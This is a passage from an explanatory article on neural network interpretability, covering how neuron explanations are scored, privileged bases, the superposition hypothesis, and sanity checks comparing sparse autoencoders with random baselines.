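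The last requirement is to score the whole range of activations. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) point out in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that checking whether a description fits the top inputs measures only what they call recall. Suppose a unit responds to dogs and cats but not to bears, monkeys or flamingos. The description "animal" fits all its top images, so its recall is perfect, just like that of the correct description, "pet". To test different scores, the researchers took correct descriptions and added random inputs until each covered twice as many as it should. A good score should fall when this happens, but recall never fell. Correlation between the description and the activations fell for nearly every neuron, but for only about 60% of them when half the inputs came from the top of the ranking and half were random. Intersection over union, the measure used in Network Dissection,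 also passed this test.

Oikarinen and colleagues estimated that having people label every image would cost about $600 for one neuron and one description, with three raters per image. To reduce the cost, they mostly show raters images that strongly excite the neuron and that a cheap model predicts will match the description, then reweight the answers to estimate the result of a uniform sample. They first estimated that this needs about 30 times fewer labels than uniform sampling. A later version of the work, *Beyond Top Activations*, estimates about 13 times fewer. The method needs only a description and a score for each image, so researchers can also apply it to random directions.

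## How does the finding bear on superposition and on sparse autoencoder features?

The superposition hypothesis is consistent with the 2013 paper's claim that single units need not be a network's units of meaning. Under the hypothesis, however, particular directions carry the meaning, so a random direction should give only a blend of them. Researchers train sparse autoencoders to find those particular directions. Two recent studies compared sparse autoencoders with random controls, and the two scored nearly the same on several standard measures of success.

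### Why units are special in some layers and not in others

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a basis privileged when something in the architecture makes its directions different from all others. The usual cause is a nonlinearity such as max(x, 0), which acts on each coordinate separately. If a unit represents only one feature (a property of the input that the network represents), this function can remove the feature's weak or negative values without affecting other features. If several features share the unit, the function acts on their sum, and one can distort another. Training therefore puts some pressure on features to line up with units, although Elhage and colleagues stress that this often doesn't happen.

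If a layer has no activation function that acts on each unit separately, little in training favors the units over other directions. Word embeddings are one example, since they can be rotated without changing the model's predictions. Another is the residual stream of a transformer, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. Elhage and colleagues think it only makes sense to ask whether a neuron is interpretable if the layer has a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture favors the directions of individual units.

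*The Spotlight Resonance Method* supports this account with an experiment on small networks that learned to reconstruct images. Their nonlinearity acted along directions the experimenter chose instead of along the units. In one network, it acted along 48 directions in a layer of 24 units. After training, activations clustered around the chosen directions rather than the units, while the untrained network showed no such pattern. The experiment indicates that the nonlinearity gives units their special status, though clustering around a direction doesn't prove that the direction matches a concept people would recognise.

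This fits the results from AlexNet and BERT. A random rotation removed most unique detectors in AlexNet, while random directions did about as well as neurons in BERT's final layer, which has no such nonlinearity. But the two studies also used different kinds of data and different tests. Annotators who saw only top-activating examples might have missed a difference in AlexNet too.

Privileged bases also can't explain why Szegedy et al. and Bau et al. disagreed about AlexNet. All of its hidden layers use max(x, 0), so both groups studied a layer with a privileged basis. The difference between their tests is a more likely explanation.

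### How a layer can represent more features than it has units

Even in a layer with a privileged basis, many units respond to several unrelated things. The superposition hypothesis explains this by proposing that the layer represents more features than it has units. The features then can't each have their own unit, and their directions can't all be at right angles to one another, so the directions overlap.

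Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this with tiny networks. One had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five. In the notation of Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, the network computes

h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where x holds the five features, h holds the two numbers, and ReLU is another name for max(x, 0). When the features were usually present, the trained network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network represented all five, with their directions arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

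The geometry of the pentagon shows why this works. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.31, and the others are 144 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.81. Suppose only feature 1 is present, with strength 1. Reading h along the five directions in order gives

1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31.

Subtracting 0.31 from each value and setting negative results to 0 leaves 0.69 for feature 1 and 0 for the rest. Slightly longer vectors would bring the 0.69 back to 1.

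The scheme fails when features 1 and 3 are both present. Each gives a reading of only 0.19, while feature 2, which is absent, gives 0.62. But if each feature occurs independently 10% of the time, only about 8% of inputs contain more than one. The network makes occasional errors in exchange for representing three more features.

The number of almost perpendicular directions in a layer can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues write that it is very unclear what to generalise from their toy results to real networks.

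### What a random direction measures under superposition

Under superposition, most directions don't correspond to any one feature. In an example from Elhage and colleagues, "cat" and "car" are features, while "cat + car" and "cat − car" seem to be mixtures of features. A random direction is a mixture of far more features.

A random direction mixes features so thoroughly that it usually aligns only weakly with any one of them. Suppose a feature's direction f and a random direction v both have length 1 in a layer with n units, and the axes are rotated so that f is one of them. The squares of v's coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each averages 1/n. The coordinate along f is the cosine between v and f, so the typical cosine is 1/√n. In the 256-unit layer of AlexNet that Bau and colleagues rotated, this is 1/16, or about 0.06. Even the best match among 256 features at right angles to one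 another would usually have a cosine of only about 0.19.

Suppose an input contains 20 features of strength 1, whose directions are scattered at random. Projecting the input onto another random direction adds up 20 contributions of about 0.06, some positive and some negative. The total is typically about 0.28 in size, and all of it is interference. Projecting onto the direction of one of the 20 features gives about 1, with roughly the same amount of interference, so the signal from that feature is fairly clear.

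In a network with superposition, clustering can still make a random direction's top examples look alike, so the 2013 pictures are compatible with superposition. They are not evidence for it, because they would also be compatible with a network that has few features, none of them aligned with a unit.

As an example of the second kind, suppose a layer has two units and two features, with "cat" along (1, 1) and "car" along (1, −1). Unit 1 responds to both cats and cars, so it is polysemantic, but the two features are at right angles and there is no superposition. Bereska and Gavves list this among the possible explanations of polysemantic units. They also list redundancy caused by noise during training, which can spread one feature over several units. The distinction matters in practice because rotating the layer by 45 degrees would give "cat" and "car" a coordinate each, but no rotation can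 give every feature its own coordinate when there are more features than dimensions.

### How later work cites the 2013 finding

*The Spotlight Resonance Method* cites Szegedy and colleagues as finding no alignment between representations and units, but describes an emerging consensus that at least some alignment exists. Other writers mention the finding as an early observation of polysemantic units.

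That last use goes beyond the evidence. Most of the 2013 captions for units named a single theme, and the paper includes no count of unrelated meanings. The finding is even further from demonstrating superposition, which would require evidence that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

### Sparse autoencoders and their interpretability scores

If features outnumber dimensions, researchers need a method that can return more directions than the layer has units. A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list z, most of whose entries are zero:

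z = f(W_enc x + b_enc).

The decoder then rebuilds x from the few active entries, each multiplied by its own direction dⱼ:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b_dec.

Training reduces the error of this reconstruction while keeping z sparse. Each entry of z is called a latent. The encoder determines which inputs activate a latent, and the decoder determines the direction the latent adds to the reconstruction.

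An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of latents, too many for people to examine, so researchers often score them with a pair of language models, as van der Ben and colleagues did. The first model describes a latent based on text that strongly activates it, and the second uses the description to predict which other passages activate the latent. Unlike the 2013 captions, the description is tested on passages that the first model didn't see.

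### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether these scores depend on what a language model has learned. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of copies with random weights, then scored 100 latents from each autoencoder.

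In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, but in the smallest models the random versions scored noticeably lower. As a further control, Heap and colleagues took a trained model and replaced the vector for each token (a word or word fragment) with new noise every time the token appeared, which lowered the scores almost to chance.

The contrast between the controls suggests that the interpretable latents in a random transformer respond to particular tokens. A transformer with random weights still starts from the same vector whenever it reads the same token, so a latent can specialise in that token. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. The scores did not reflect this difference because "activates on this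 token" is an easy description to write and check.

A reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* made the same point about single-token latents. The thread also quotes an earlier control from Anthropic's first paper on sparse autoencoders, published in 2023. The researchers trained an autoencoder on a one-layer model with random weights and found many single-token latents, but couldn't make much sense of the others.

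Other measures do separate trained networks from random ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an experiment on transformers trained on chess games, where researchers can check results against the known board position. Autoencoders fitted to a trained chess model scored 0.85 for reconstructing the board, compared with 0.01 for a random model.

### Autoencoders with random parts

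Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. Their main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model whose activations have 2,304 dimensions there. Each autoencoder had 73,728 latents, and the results below are for versions with about 160 active at a time. They compared ordinary autoencoders with three baselines:

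- With a frozen decoder, the directions dⱼ stay at their random starting values, and the encoder learns normally.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine with its random start must stay at 0.8 or higher.
- With a frozen encoder, the weights that determine what activates each latent stay random, while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

According to the abstract, the baselines matched ordinary autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). Sparse probing measures how well a single latent predicts a concept such as a person's profession. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering related ones, such as the language people speak there.

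These pairs don't all come from the same baseline. Here are the averages over three runs for one common type of autoencoder, BatchTopK:

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The 0.69 for probing came from the frozen decoder, and the 0.73 for editing came from the soft-frozen one. No baseline matched the trained autoencoder on every measure. The strictly frozen decoder was much worse at reconstruction, and the result was similar for JumpReLU, another type of autoencoder (0.58 against 0.85). Across three layers in two language models, the fully trained version was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

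Still, the gaps on probing are small for directions that training could not change. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that scores in the standard test suite vary more between repeated evaluations, and distinguish autoencoders less well, than researchers had assumed. A near tie on such a score may therefore reflect the score's limitations more than any similarity between the autoencoders.

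### How random the baselines are

A latent's direction can turn by up to 37 degrees and still have a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start, which is a lot in 2,304 dimensions. The direction can be 0.8 times the random start plus 0.6 times a learned vector at right angles to that start. If the learned vector points almost exactly along a feature, the latent's cosine with that feature is about 0.6. A random direction would typically have a cosine of 0.02 with the feature.

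Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that a given feature is within reach of any of the 73,728 directions is less than one in 10³¹⁵. That effectively rules out an exact match, but the directions could still have a substantial learned component. The group's stricter versions weaken this objection somewhat, because when the cosine had to stay above 0.95, the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

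The frozen decoder in the table isn't entirely random either, because Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the model's activations. The directions therefore tended to point where the activations vary most. When the directions were drawn uniformly, explained variance was 0.43 instead of 0.57, though the probing score fell only to 0.67.

A more basic difference from the 2013 experiment is that both kinds of frozen decoder are paired with a trained encoder. The encoder determines which inputs activate a latent, and interpretability and probing scores depend on those inputs. High scores for these baselines therefore don't show that random directions pick out coherent inputs.

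The frozen encoder is the closest equivalent to the 2013 test, because each of its latents activates when an input scores high enough along a random direction. About 30% of these latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5, while fully trained latents averaged 0.90. By this measure, random directions are sometimes interpretable, but much less often than learned ones. This test is stricter than looking at top images because it includes text that activates the latent at various strengths.

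Korznikov and colleagues have further evidence that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well and still miss most of the features. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. Three of four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance but found only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth found 43%. They describe their work as a critique of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

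### Responses and further controls

The closest thing to a published reply seems to be the discussion in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. It notes that every baseline still has trained parts, so the results limit what the scores can prove about learned directions but don't show that learning is useless. It also cites a 2025 experiment by Makelov and co-workers in which GPT-2 had to predict which of two people a sentence should mention next. They tested whether editing a few latents could reproduce the effect of swapping in activations from a different sentence, and a frozen random decoder did markedly worse than trained ones.

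*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) uses a frozen random decoder as a routine control. The paper studies models that represent each 10-metre patch of land as a vector. In one of these models, 88% of the trained autoencoder's latents matched at most one of 20 groups of concepts, such as water or cropland, while a typical original coordinate matched 12. This selectivity is weak evidence for the learned directions, because the random decoder produced similarly selective latents and most of the trained latents matched no group at all. Benson and colleagues conclude that the selectivity comes from sparsity. The trained autoencoder did reconstruct the vectors better, leaving one-eighth as much variance unexplained as the version with the random decoder.

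Even in fully trained sparse autoencoders, the learned features depend partly on the random starting values. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in those values. When the autoencoders had 131,000 latents and were trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents in one had a close match in the other. Smaller autoencoders and some other designs had more overlap.

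In a smaller model, latents that reappeared in more runs tended to be easier to explain, but many that appeared in only one run also had good explanations. A direction can therefore be interpretable even if another training run would not find it. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an autoencoder's latents as a useful way to divide up activation space rather than as a complete list of the features the model uses.
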